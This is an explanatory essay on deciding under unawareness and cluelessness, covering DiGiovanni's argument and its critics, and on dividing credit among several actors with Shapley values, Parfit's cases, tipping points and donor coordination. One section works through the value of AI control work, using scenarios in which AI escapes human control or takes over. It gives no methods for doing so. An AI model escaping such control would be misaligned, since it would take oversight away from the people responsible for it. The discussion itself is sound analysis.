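*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) defines unawareness more narrowly, as the inability to entertain a proposition at all. Unawareness in this sense is hard to model. The conservationist cannot think "I am unaware that the moth may eat native plants", because the thought would make her aware of it. In 1998 the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the standard models of belief cannot represent unawareness that meets three conditions of this sort. The conservationist can still think "I have probably missed something", and a catch-all represents that thought.

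### A probability without a value

Suppose the foundation looks back at 20 earlier decisions and finds that in three of them, nobody had listed what mattered most. It could then give the catch-all a probability of 3/20, or 0.15. This figure is rough, but it has some basis. The fault-tree experiment suggests that people usually set the catch-all's probability too low.

The fund's leverage in the catch-all is much harder to estimate. The foundation estimated a gain of 10 percentage points in the contested world by thinking through what extra money would do there, but it can't do that for a future nobody has described. Robust decision making doesn't help, since the computer searches only the futures analysts have put into the model.

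The foundation can still set limits. The fund was worth 2.31 points across its listed futures. If the catch-all has probability u, and the fund's effect there is L, then

expected impact = (1 − u) × 2.31 + u × L.

Suppose L could be anything from −10 to +10. The table also compares the fund with the malaria nets, which are assumed to save as many lives as 1.5 points of containment in every future.

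| Probability of the catch-all | Expected impact of the fund | Better than doing nothing? | Better than the nets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.69 to 2.69 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.46 to 3.46 | Yes | Unclear |
| 0.30 | −1.38 to 4.62 | Unclear | Unclear |

The fund is clearly better than doing nothing when u is below about 0.19, but once u is above about 0.07, it is unclear whether the fund is better than the nets.

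These thresholds depend heavily on the worst case. If the worst case were −50 points, the fund's expected value could be negative once u passed 0.04. If the worst case were only −2, the expected value would stay positive until u reached 0.54. The foundation may be able to limit the harm without knowing what the missing futures are, for instance by releasing the money in stages and stopping if something goes wrong. If this kept the worst case to −2, the fund would be worth at least 1.66 points when u is 0.15, and would beat the nets after all.

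Two plans can have overlapping ranges even when one is clearly better. The drug trial was worth 2.75 points across the listed futures, so at u = 0.15 its range is 0.84 to 3.84, which overlaps heavily with the fund's. But if anything unforeseen would help or harm both plans equally, the trial is ahead by 0.37 points however large that effect is. The foundation should therefore ask how differently the plans would fare in a surprise, which is often easier to judge than how either would fare alone.

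### Revising the list after a discovery

Now suppose the foundation thinks of a fourth possibility, that the virus also lives in farm animals and will keep returning from them. It gives this possibility a probability of 0.1, so the probabilities of the other three must fall by a total of 0.1.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. For any two possibilities A and B that were already on the list,

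P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

The easy, contested and hopeless worlds had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To make room for the new possibility, each shrinks by a tenth, to 0.45, 0.18 and 0.27. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian updating, in which ruling out a possibility raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. The catch-all calculation applied the same proportional reduction when it multiplied the whole 2.31 by 1 − u.

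Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can rightly change the ratios. In one of their examples, someone is guessing whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that its language may be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner probably prefers films with easy language, and the person guessing associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy, although the person had considered both from the start.

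The same could happen to the foundation. Thinking about farm animals might make it realise that some early patients probably caught the virus from livestock and not from each other. That would be a sign that the virus spreads slowly between people, so the foundation should shift probability from the contested world to the easy one. If the three probabilities became 0.55, 0.08 and 0.27, the old worlds would contribute 1.13 points to the fund's expected impact, compared with 2.08 under reverse Bayesianism.

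A defender of the rule can reply that the foundation first added a possibility, which left the ratios unchanged, and then separately reconsidered the evidence about the early patients. This reply preserves the rule but makes it less useful, because a new idea usually leads people to reconsider their old evidence. Keeping the ratios is a sensible starting point when a discovery has no bearing on the other possibilities.

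People can often predict that they will discover something without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that planners can allow for this with fairly modest changes to standard decision theory. Roughly, planners' current beliefs should match the beliefs they expect to hold once they are aware of more possibilities. If a foundation's discoveries have usually lowered its estimates, it should lower its next estimate before making any new discovery. This advice helps only people who know whether their discoveries tend to raise or lower their estimates.

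### Cluelessness

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about the effects of an action. She calls the first simple cluelessness. Stopping to help someone across the road, for example, holds up traffic, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a tyrant. But walking on is just as likely to have such an effect, so Greaves thinks one can ignore the possibility.

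In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects are better than another's, reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Malaria nets, for example, save children's lives, but they may also change a population's size and how fast its economy grows. People can argue either that these changes would be good in the long run or that they would be bad.

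Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this problem with a principle called the maximality rule. Someone who cannot settle on one set of probabilities keeps every set that seems reasonable, and rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every one of those sets. Mogensen argues that this rule makes it hard to defend many priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. When the catch-all has a probability of 0.15, for instance, the rule permits the foundation to choose either the fund or the nets.

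### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes this further in an argument about impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone their actions affect, however far away or far in the future. How much they value a future depends on the details of how all of it goes. But people can only think about the distant future in coarse hypotheses, such as "AI takes over", each of which covers a vast number of different worlds.

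*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) therefore replaces the single expected value with a range. The planner thinks of some more detailed versions of each hypothesis, gives each version a value, and keeps every reasonable way of dividing the hypothesis's probability among them. Suppose one version of "AI takes over" is worth 0 and another is worth 1. If the planner can only narrow the second version's share of the probability to 10–60%, the hypothesis is worth between 0.1 and 0.6. The planner does the same for the catch-all. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities.

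The range does not represent a single true value that is still unknown. If the fund were exactly as good as doing nothing, an extra 0.1 points would make it better. But adding 0.1 points to a range of −1.38 to 4.62 gives −1.28 to 4.72, which still includes zero, so the comparison with doing nothing remains unclear.

DiGiovanni concludes that the ranges are too wide to rank any strategy above another, so impartial altruists should suspend judgment between them. This does not mean that all strategies are equally good, and other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, still apply. The conclusion also does not extend to most everyday decisions. People understand sandwiches and have eaten many, so they can reasonably ignore the chance that some unimagined mechanism will make the next one fatal. Much of an ordinary epidemic fund's work is also familiar, and the foundation can soon see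 whether it is going wrong. If the foundation cares only about containing the virus, the argument does not show that its range must be too wide to rank strategies.

### A worked example on AI control

DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they do little harm even if their goals conflict with ours. The example sorts the long-term future into four kinds. The work changes the probability of each kind, and these changes must add up to zero. Values are on a scale where a future run by AI that has escaped human control is worth between 0 and 1. The last two columns show one combination of guesses from within the ranges:

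| Who shapes the long-term future | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value | One guess at the change | One guess at the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has escaped control | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Malevolent humans | The remainder | −0.5 to 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 | +0.9 | 0 |

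With these guesses, the work is worth

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the total is −0.0122. The total is negative whenever that value is below 1.42.

DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of guesses. In the first pair, the total is +0.0005 if the work makes an AI takeover slightly less likely, but −0.0045 if it makes a takeover slightly more likely and other fairly good futures less likely. The second outcome could happen if companies became complacent about safety. In the other pair, both guesses have the work making an AI takeover 0.2 points less likely. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if only a fifth does and the rest goes to "anything else".

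These reversals depend on some debatable combinations of estimates. The first requires runaway AI to produce a much better future (0.7) than benevolent humans (0.2), and the last requires "anything else" to be worse than an AI takeover. A planner who finds these combinations implausible can leave them out and get a narrower range. DiGiovanni calls the estimates wild guesses. They show that ranges this wide don't determine the sign, but not that such wide ranges are necessary.

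A simpler example avoids part of this objection. Suppose everyone agrees that benevolent humans are better than runaway AI, which is better than malevolent humans, and that a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from AI to malevolent humans. Knowing the order of the futures is not enough to tell whether the project helps. If the three futures are worth 0.55, 0.5 and −0.5, the gain is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the project does harm. The same is true whenever the difference in value between AI and malevolent humans is more than ten times the difference between benevolent humans and AI.

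### Whether unknown effects cancel out

If nobody knows whether the missing futures are good or bad for a plan, perhaps the catch-all should have a value of zero. At u = 0.15, the fund would then be worth 1.96 points, more than the nets.

In *Cluelessness*, a June 2026 summary of the argument, DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two sides balance exactly. Discovering one new consequence should also change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, which would upset any balance.

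The second point is weaker than the first. Arepo, commenting on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), a call for prize essays on the argument, wrote that people who learn something should simply revise their estimate. The possibility of a later revision is no reason to avoid an estimate of zero beforehand. We may give a coin of unknown bias a 50% chance of heads before the first toss and a different chance after it.

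The first point is harder to answer because planners have some information. They have thought of reasons on both sides but do not know how to weigh them, so DiGiovanni considers an estimate of zero as arbitrary as any other. Arepo replied that every belief looks arbitrary if traced back far enough, and that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions. Zero is reasonable for effects we know nothing about, such as which children will be born after a traffic delay, but it is much harder to defend when a plan has known side effects that are both good and bad.

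### Whether intuition can tell good from bad

Another reply is that an experienced planner's sense of which option is better is probably right slightly more often than chance. If it were right 51% of the time, and the possible gain and loss were equal, following it would be worth 2% of the gain on average. Superforecasters predict complicated events well without listing every cause, so intuition may take account of things that people have not consciously considered.

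DiGiovanni responds that geopolitical forecasts depend on people and states behaving in fairly familiar ways, while the distant future may depend on things nobody has experienced. The possibilities that come to mind are also a biased sample, because they reflect what planners read, whom they talk to and what interests them. New considerations have often reversed whether a plan seemed to do good or harm. Early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found AI companies. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent may lead them to eat smaller animals, and therefore more of them. One critic of DiGiovanni described donating to a shrimp welfare charity as robustly beneficial, but about six months later no longer knew whether the charity's main work did good or harm, because it might affect animals in the soil.

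These cases do not show how often a discovery reverses a plan's sign, because people remember reversals and nobody has counted the discoveries that left the sign unchanged. But nobody has scored intuitions about the distant future either, so there is no direct evidence for even the 51%.

Jim Buhler points out in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that it is unclear where the line falls between an understanding good enough to act on and one that is too coarse. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about the missing details. By this test, the foundation can prefer the fund to the nets if the catch-all's probability is 0.05, but not if it is 0.15. Since that probability is a rough guess, the test's result can be as uncertain as the comparison it is meant to settle.

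Ben West suggests in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people surprised by an argument often knew all the relevant facts already but had not put them together. On this view, their estimates are the latest results of an unfinished calculation. If that is right, a reversal in their estimate shows that they should keep thinking, but not, by itself, that their current estimate is worthless.

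### Simple plans and past successes

Some strategies may work well whatever happens. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions were worth promoting. The same aims may be good choices now.

DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. Those aims helped because human societies kept working in broadly similar ways, and the record looks worse if one counts the animals in factory farms, which a stable and prosperous civilisation made possible. In a less encouraging example from Greaves and MacAskill, medieval altruists who cared about the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and would probably not have thought of promoting science. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of past altruists, so a few examples cannot settle the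 matter.

Another advantage of simple arguments is that fewer steps can go wrong. A plan's direct effect is usually more certain than any one of its remote effects, but there may be a great many remote effects. Suppose the direct effect is certain and worth 10, and there are 400 possible remote effects, each with a 5% chance of happening and a size of 10. About 20 of them will happen. If half are good and half are bad, they cancel on average and the plan is worth 10. If more than 52.5% are bad, the plan does harm on average. We can't tell from a simple argument for the direct effect whether the true share is 50% or 55%.

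Some altruists would therefore save their money, do research and leave the decision to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni thinks that even this could backfire, for example if other donors copied them and missed an urgent opportunity. For a foundation with a local goal, that risk seems small compared with the value of learning more. The risk matters more to someone who counts every consequence and cannot bound the side effects.

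### Having to choose anyway

Planners cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. DiGiovanni agrees, but replies that having to choose does not give them a reason to prefer one option over another. Toby Crisford argues more pragmatically in *A case for ignoring unawareness* that if DiGiovanni's argument is right, no option is better than any other, so we may as well assume that it is wrong.

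This would work if every option were worth zero when the argument is right, but DiGiovanni says that their value is then indeterminate. Suppose a planner gives the argument a 50% chance of being right. If it is wrong, a plan is worth 2, and if it is right, the plan is worth anything from −10 to +10. The plan's expected value is then anything from −4 to +6. Ignoring the argument can also be a mistake because there are other reasons for acting. If a plan involves deceiving people, and only its supposed benefits to the distant future could justify that, then doubts about those benefits are a good reason to drop it. But when two plans are equally honest and kind, DiGiovanni's argument gives no reason against choosing the one that looks better, as long as the planner doesn't claim to have shown that it has more impact.

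A commenter on *Cluelessness* cites the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued in 2010 that people should always have precise probabilities. Elga imagines two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But someone who can say only that the event has a 10–80% chance may turn down the first bet and then the second. DiGiovanni replies to a similar objection that it requires people to ignore their earlier choices. Someone who remembers the first bet can make sure to accept at least one of the two. This is a fair answer for two bets announced together, but less helpful to planners, who rarely know what choices they will face next.

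Other critics accept that there may be no single expected value and look for a better way to decide without one. The competition drew 76 essays in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an essay that would transform the debate. They also report that the judges had not significantly changed their minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had all helped to develop these ideas, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

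Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which won first prize, shows that it is too strong to say that no option is ever better than another. Suppose there are two reasonable sets of probabilities. A cautious plan is worth 4 on both. One bold plan is worth 10 on the first set and 0 on the second, and another is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second. No plan beats another on both sets, but tossing a coin to choose between the bold plans is worth 5 on both, so it beats the cautious plan. Such cases are harder to find in practice, and Thornley has conceded in the comments that the essay's test for finding them does not work. Clifton adds that a plan that is best on one reasonable set may still look terrible on another.

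Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* proposes that preferences come in degrees. One of its formulas scores a preference by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. At u = 0.15, the fund's range has a midpoint of 1.96 and a half-width of 1.5, and the nets are worth exactly 1.5. The score is (1.96 − 1.5) / 1.5 = 0.31, a mild preference for the fund. But midpoints depend on where the ranges end, and Clifton doubts that anyone can say where that is. If the fund could do up to 20 points of harm in the catch-all instead of 10, the score would be −0.13, in favour of the nets.

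Clifton has suggested bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one cannot weigh and deciding by the rest. A donor would then choose the nets because they save lives soon. DiGiovanni objects that one can divide the effects in other ways. The donor could instead consider only the chance that the nets make some enormously good future less likely, and ignore the lives saved. The essay that shared second prize with Vinding's considers each affected person separately to make the division less arbitrary. DiGiovanni found this promising but doubts that it would settle the case of the nets, which seem likely to help some people in the distant future and harm others.

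## Dividing credit when several actors cause one result

Even planners who have thought of every important future can go wrong when several of them estimate their impact on the same result. Suppose two funders are considering a water project worth 100 to the people who will use it. If the project needs money from both and both pay, each has an impact of 100, because the project would fail if either withheld its money. If one payment is enough but both pay, each has an impact of 0. The individual impacts add up to 200 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the project is worth 100 in both.

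Both sums are calculated correctly. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for the debater each made the whole difference, since any one of them could have changed the result by acting differently.

People go wrong when they add such figures together or compare them with only their own costs. In *Shapley values*, Sempere imagines that saving a life takes a charity, a researcher who evaluates it, a writer who popularizes it and a donor, each spending $5,000. Each can truthfully report saving a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000.

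### What each person does and what a group does

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows that giving each person an equal share of the credit for a result leads to bad decisions. In one example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four are available, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives. That is more than ten, so a fifth person who goes by shares will join, and the ten will die even though the other four could have saved the miners without help.

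One could subtract from the fifth rescuer's share whatever their joining takes from the others. The other four shares each fall from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20, which cancels the fifth's own share of 20. This gives the right answer here, but subtraction is not enough when only four people are available and one of them could save fifty others alone. That person's share of the miners' rescue is 25 lives, so they would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners would die. To avoid this, one must also add the 75 lives by which joining raises the other three shares. Each of the four then counts all hundred lives, which is their individual impact.

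But individual impact doesn't fully capture responsibility when several people each do enough to cause a result. In another of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, yet both acted wrongly. Parfit explains that they belong to a group that together killed him. The group is the smallest set of people who could have prevented the death by all acting differently. Requiring the smallest set excludes bystanders, who could otherwise be added because it would still be true that the man would have lived if everyone in the group had acted differently.

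### Spending 120 to gain 100

Now suppose the water project needs 60 from each funder. Each reasons that paying makes a difference of 100, so both pay, and together they spend 120 on something worth 100. The table gives the value of the project minus all the money spent:

| | Second funder pays | Second funder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First funder pays | −20 | −60 |
| First funder refuses | −60 | 0 |

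If each funder expects the other to pay, paying is the better choice for both, because refusing would waste the other's 60, but they still end up worse off than if both had refused. Parfit describes the same pattern in what he calls co-ordination problems, where everyone can choose the best act given what the others do and the group can still miss the best outcome. He concludes that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade it to do so if they can. The funders here can do this simply by talking before they pay.

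### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, would also have stopped them. To calculate it, one imagines the actors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages that figure over every possible order. If v(S) is the value a group S can produce and there are n actors, then actor i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

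where the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

When the project needs both payments, the funder who arrives first adds 0 and the other adds 100. Each arrives first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50. When one payment is enough, the first to arrive adds 100 and the other adds 0, so each Shapley value is again 50. Since 50 is less than 60, neither funder would pay.

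Sempere also considers an organisation with one post and two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Filling the post is worth 100.

| Order of arrival | Organisation adds | Applicant A adds | Applicant B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Organisation, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, organisation, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, organisation, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, organisation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
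| B, A, organisation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The individual impacts would be 100 for the organisation and 0 for each applicant. With more applicants, the organisation's Shapley value rises, reaching 87.5 with seven. (Sempere's figure for seven, 85.7, is the one for six.)

Sempere's main argument for the Shapley value is that no other way of dividing credit has all four of these attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable actors get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and an actor's share in two separate projects combined is the sum of their shares in each. Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, each get half the credit under this method. Simple counterfactual reasoning gives each of them none, because the other would have invented it anyway.

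Sempere also argues that people who maximise their Shapley values make better choices. Suppose twenty people can each either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them or work alone on something worth 10. People who each count the full 100 as their own will join, so the group produces 100. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is 5, so people who go by that figure will work alone and produce 200 in total.

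In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), David Manheim argues that counting only individual impact discourages cooperation. Donors who say they saved a life with $5,000 of malaria nets leave out the officials who collected the malaria data, the partners who paid for distribution and the families who use the nets. Donors may also try to get others to fund shared goals so they can save their own money for something else.

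Manheim's main example is three teams trying to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two are trying anyway, a team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so its counterfactual impact is 12.5 percentage points. The three impacts add up to 37.5 points, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Each team's Shapley value is a third of that 87.5%, or about 29.2 points. Manheim worried that if a vaccine were worth only three times what each team would spend, all three would look at the 12.5% and give up.

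### Credit for the past and choices about the future

Several commenters on Manheim's post objected that this is a good way to divide credit but a bad way to make decisions. A funder choosing whether to pay for the water project needs to know what will happen after each choice. Suppose the first funder foresees that paying will persuade the second to pay too. Paying then produces a gain of 100 at a total cost of 120, a net loss of 20, while refusing produces no gain and no cost. The funder who thought the project was a bargain had counted the benefit of the second payment but not its cost.

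Toby Crisford tested Shapley values on the vaccine teams, supposing that a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2:

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If a third team knows the other two will try, it should stay out, because it would add only 1 in value at a cost of 2. But with three teams, each one's Shapley value is 7/3, or about 2.3. That is more than the cost of 2, so if the teams decided by Shapley value, all three would try, and the total net value would fall from 2 to 1.

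The opposite error occurs in the case that worried Manheim. If the vaccine is worth 6 and each attempt costs 2, each team's Shapley value is 5.25/3 = 1.75. This is less than the cost, so no team would try, although a single team's attempt would produce an expected value of 3.

The next table compares the two methods. The column for individual impact assumes that the person deciding correctly predicts what the others will do.

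| Decision | Best choice | Choice by individual impact | Choice by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 60 for the water project when the other funder has already paid | Pay | Pay (100 against 60) | Refuse (50 against 60) |
| Pay 60 when this will draw out the other 60 | Refuse | Refuse (−20 against 0) | Refuse (50 against 60) |
| Join four rescuers who can manage without help, or save ten people | Save the ten | Save the ten (10 against 0) | Join (20 against 10) |
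| Join three rescuers who need a fourth, or save fifty people | Join | Join (100 against 50) | Save the fifty (25 against 50) |
| Join the project that needs twenty people, or work alone, when nobody has committed | Work alone | Depends on what the others will do | Work alone (10 against 5) |

Shapley values do best in the last row. Someone who expects the other nineteen to join will join too, so all twenty can get stuck in the worse project. But if they can talk, they can compare 200 with 100 and pick the better plan without dividing any credit.

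Advocates of Shapley values can avoid most of the errors in the table by treating anyone who has already committed as part of the existing circumstances. If the other funder has paid, only one actor is still deciding, and that actor's Shapley value equals their individual impact of 100. Vasco Grilo wrote in the comments that people can use Shapley values without being misled if they count the undecided actors correctly. Crisford replied that the same is true of individual impact if people correctly judge how likely others are to act.

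Manheim conceded during the discussion that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but did not accept that "model counterfactuals better" was useful advice. Others usually adjust next year's budgets to what a large funder does this year, which makes the funder's counterfactuals harder to predict, and wrong guesses about other actors can also do damage. But Shapley values require predictions too, because calculating them means knowing who is undecided and what each possible group could achieve.

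### When nobody knows who is involved

A vaccine team may not know how many rivals it has. If it is equally likely to have one or two, and any rivals are certain to try, its individual impact is 25 percentage points with one rival and 12.5 with two, an average of about 19. Its Shapley value is 37.5 points with one rival and 29.2 with two, an average of about 33. Both averages depend on a guess about the number of rivals.

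Shapley values also depend on what counts as one actor. Sempere describes an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people get vaccinated. If the government counts as a single actor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though the total number of vaccinations is the same. The charity's individual impact is 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.20 each, however many actors the government counts as.

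A person's individual impact can also change after they have acted, if another actor turns up. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. The cart is full when someone arrives with one more pint. If she pours it in, a pint will overflow, and the men would have had as much water if any one of the 1,001 contributors had given nothing. Parfit judges the contributors by what they had reason to believe. The thousand were right to give because they did not expect her, and she has no reason to add her pint because she can see that the cart is full.

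### Benefits that come all at once

Charity evaluators often estimate what the next donation will do from what earlier donations did. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". This method works when benefits rise evenly with spending, as they roughly do for malaria nets, but fails when nothing happens until enough people have contributed. In their example, a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, so a farmer who assumed the second would achieve as little would never hire anyone.

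Côté and Steuwer focus mainly on campaigns against harmful customs, such as female genital mutilation and child marriage. Families may keep a custom only because others do, since a daughter who does not conform may be unable to marry. The first families to give it up are worse off, but once enough have done so, the rest quickly follow. Foot-binding in China, for example, ended within a generation after lasting a thousand years.

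Suppose 1,000 families follow such a custom, persuading each family to give it up costs $100, and the custom will collapse once 300 have done so. After a charity has spent $29,000 persuading 290 families, its results look worthless or even harmful, but the next $1,000 will persuade another 10 and free the remaining 700 from the custom. The charity's record will then look superb, even though further spending will achieve almost nothing.

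A donor who knew the tipping point could calculate their impact directly, as evaluators can for a water treatment plant with a known construction cost. Côté and Steuwer say Shapley values could handle these cases in principle, but donors almost never know where the tipping point is. Past cases are few and may not be comparable. Foot-binding, for example, existed only in China.

Parfit's discussion of voting suggests a partial answer. He cites estimates that one vote in a large, closely divided state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. But the result affects about 200 million Americans, so voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit each of them, on average, by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote. Similarly, a donor who thought the custom's tipping point was equally likely to be any number of families from 1 to 1,000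 could value persuading the first family at 1/1,000 of the benefit of ending the custom. If 290 families had given it up and the custom had not collapsed, persuading the next would be worth 1/710 of that benefit.

This gives the donor a number, but the even spread is a guess, and Côté and Steuwer doubt that such guesses are reliable. They conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of charity. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a campaign for its poor past results, but it is not evidence that such campaigns do more good than nets. Many campaigns never reach a tipping point, and Côté and Steuwer do not estimate how many do.

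### Jobs taken from other job seekers

Adding up individual gains can also hide losses to people outside a programme. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) measured such losses in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*. Private agencies gave intensive help to job seekers under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The agencies received part of their fee only when a client found a lasting job, and another part if the client was still employed six months later.

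An ordinary trial would have offered help to some job seekers at random and compared them with the rest. But if participants take jobs that the others would have had, the comparison group does worse and the programme looks better than it is. The researchers therefore sorted 235 local areas into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, with one area at each level, and then chose the individuals at random.

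The table gives the results after eight months for people who had no job at the start, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of more than six months | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People not offered help, against areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| People offered help, against areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

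About 43% of the jobless people who were offered help took it up, so the effect on participants was larger than the average effect on everyone offered it. Compared with others in the same areas, 57 more of every 1,000 participants had long-term jobs. Compared with jobless people in areas without the programme, 36 more did. But for every 1,000 participants, about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas did not take part, and 48 of them missed out on jobs they would otherwise have had, so the total number of jobs fell by 12.

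Crépon and colleagues warn against taking that fall seriously, because the margin of error easily includes zero. They could not rule out that the programme had no overall benefit. It cost €585 more per person than the usual service. Ignoring the losses to others, €100,000 would have put nearly ten more people in work at eight months, but once those losses are counted, it bought no improvement. The participants' own advantage had disappeared by twelve months.

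The evidence that participants displaced others is weaker in some respects than the totals suggest. The loss of 2.1 points was only marginally significant, and the loss of 1.3 was not significant. Losses did not clearly grow with the share of people offered help, and they appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. But losses were larger where jobs were scarce, as the researchers' model had predicted. In areas with high unemployment during the 2008 recession, people who did not take part were 7.7 points less likely to find a long-term job. The study may also have missed some losses, because the researchers had no data on job seekers who were ineligible for the programme but competed for the same jobs.

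## How wrong beliefs about other actors' plans defeat coordination

Individual impact is a good guide for someone who can predict what others will do, but funders, companies and governments usually have to guess. If several of them guess wrong about one another, they can end up with a result none of them wanted, even if each reasoned carefully.

### Everyone leaves it to someone else

Suppose either of two funders could bring about a result worth 100 by spending 10, and only one needs to act. Each thinks the other is 95% likely to do so. Each therefore expects to make a difference in only 5% of cases, which is worth 5, less than the 10 it would spend. Neither acts, and they lose a net gain of 90. Both calculated correctly from their estimates, but the estimates were wrong because each funder's confidence that the other would act led it not to act itself.

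Acting is worthwhile for each funder if the other is less than 90% likely to act. If each acts 90% of the time, both can estimate the other correctly, neither has a reason to change, and the chance that nobody acts is 1%. That chance grows with the number of funders. With ten in the same position, each acts about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is nearly 8%.

Charity donors face a version of this problem. In December 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to give a charity all the money it can use. Each can support something else after learning that the other plans to give, so both have a reason to hide their own plans and wait. GiveWell would like them to be honest and pay half each.

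GiveWell had just faced a real case, in which a donor privately told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of $6.3 million, while the donor put the figure at $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would end up with $6.3 million and the gift would add nothing. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so by disclosing the plan, the donor lost half the gift's effect. In a follow-up post, GiveWell offered the same terms to anyone else who disagreed with its targets. It accepted that some donors might now wait or hide their gifts, but expected few to do so. One commenter replied that the policy made them more likely to wait.

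The largest donor can do the most to stop the waiting. Good Ventures, a foundation that follows GiveWell's advice, expected to give slightly more that year than all the individual donors together. If it had given last, it could have topped up each charity to exactly the target, and the other donors' choices between charities would have made no difference. Instead, it announced its grants before the main giving season.

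Some evidence suggests that donors do wait for this reason. *Solving donation coordination problems* describes a poll about large fundraisers in which about half of respondents had been influenced, at least partly, by the thought that the fundraiser might reach its goal without them. The organisation lost perhaps a month of staff time to the waiting, much less than it would have lost if the money had never arrived.

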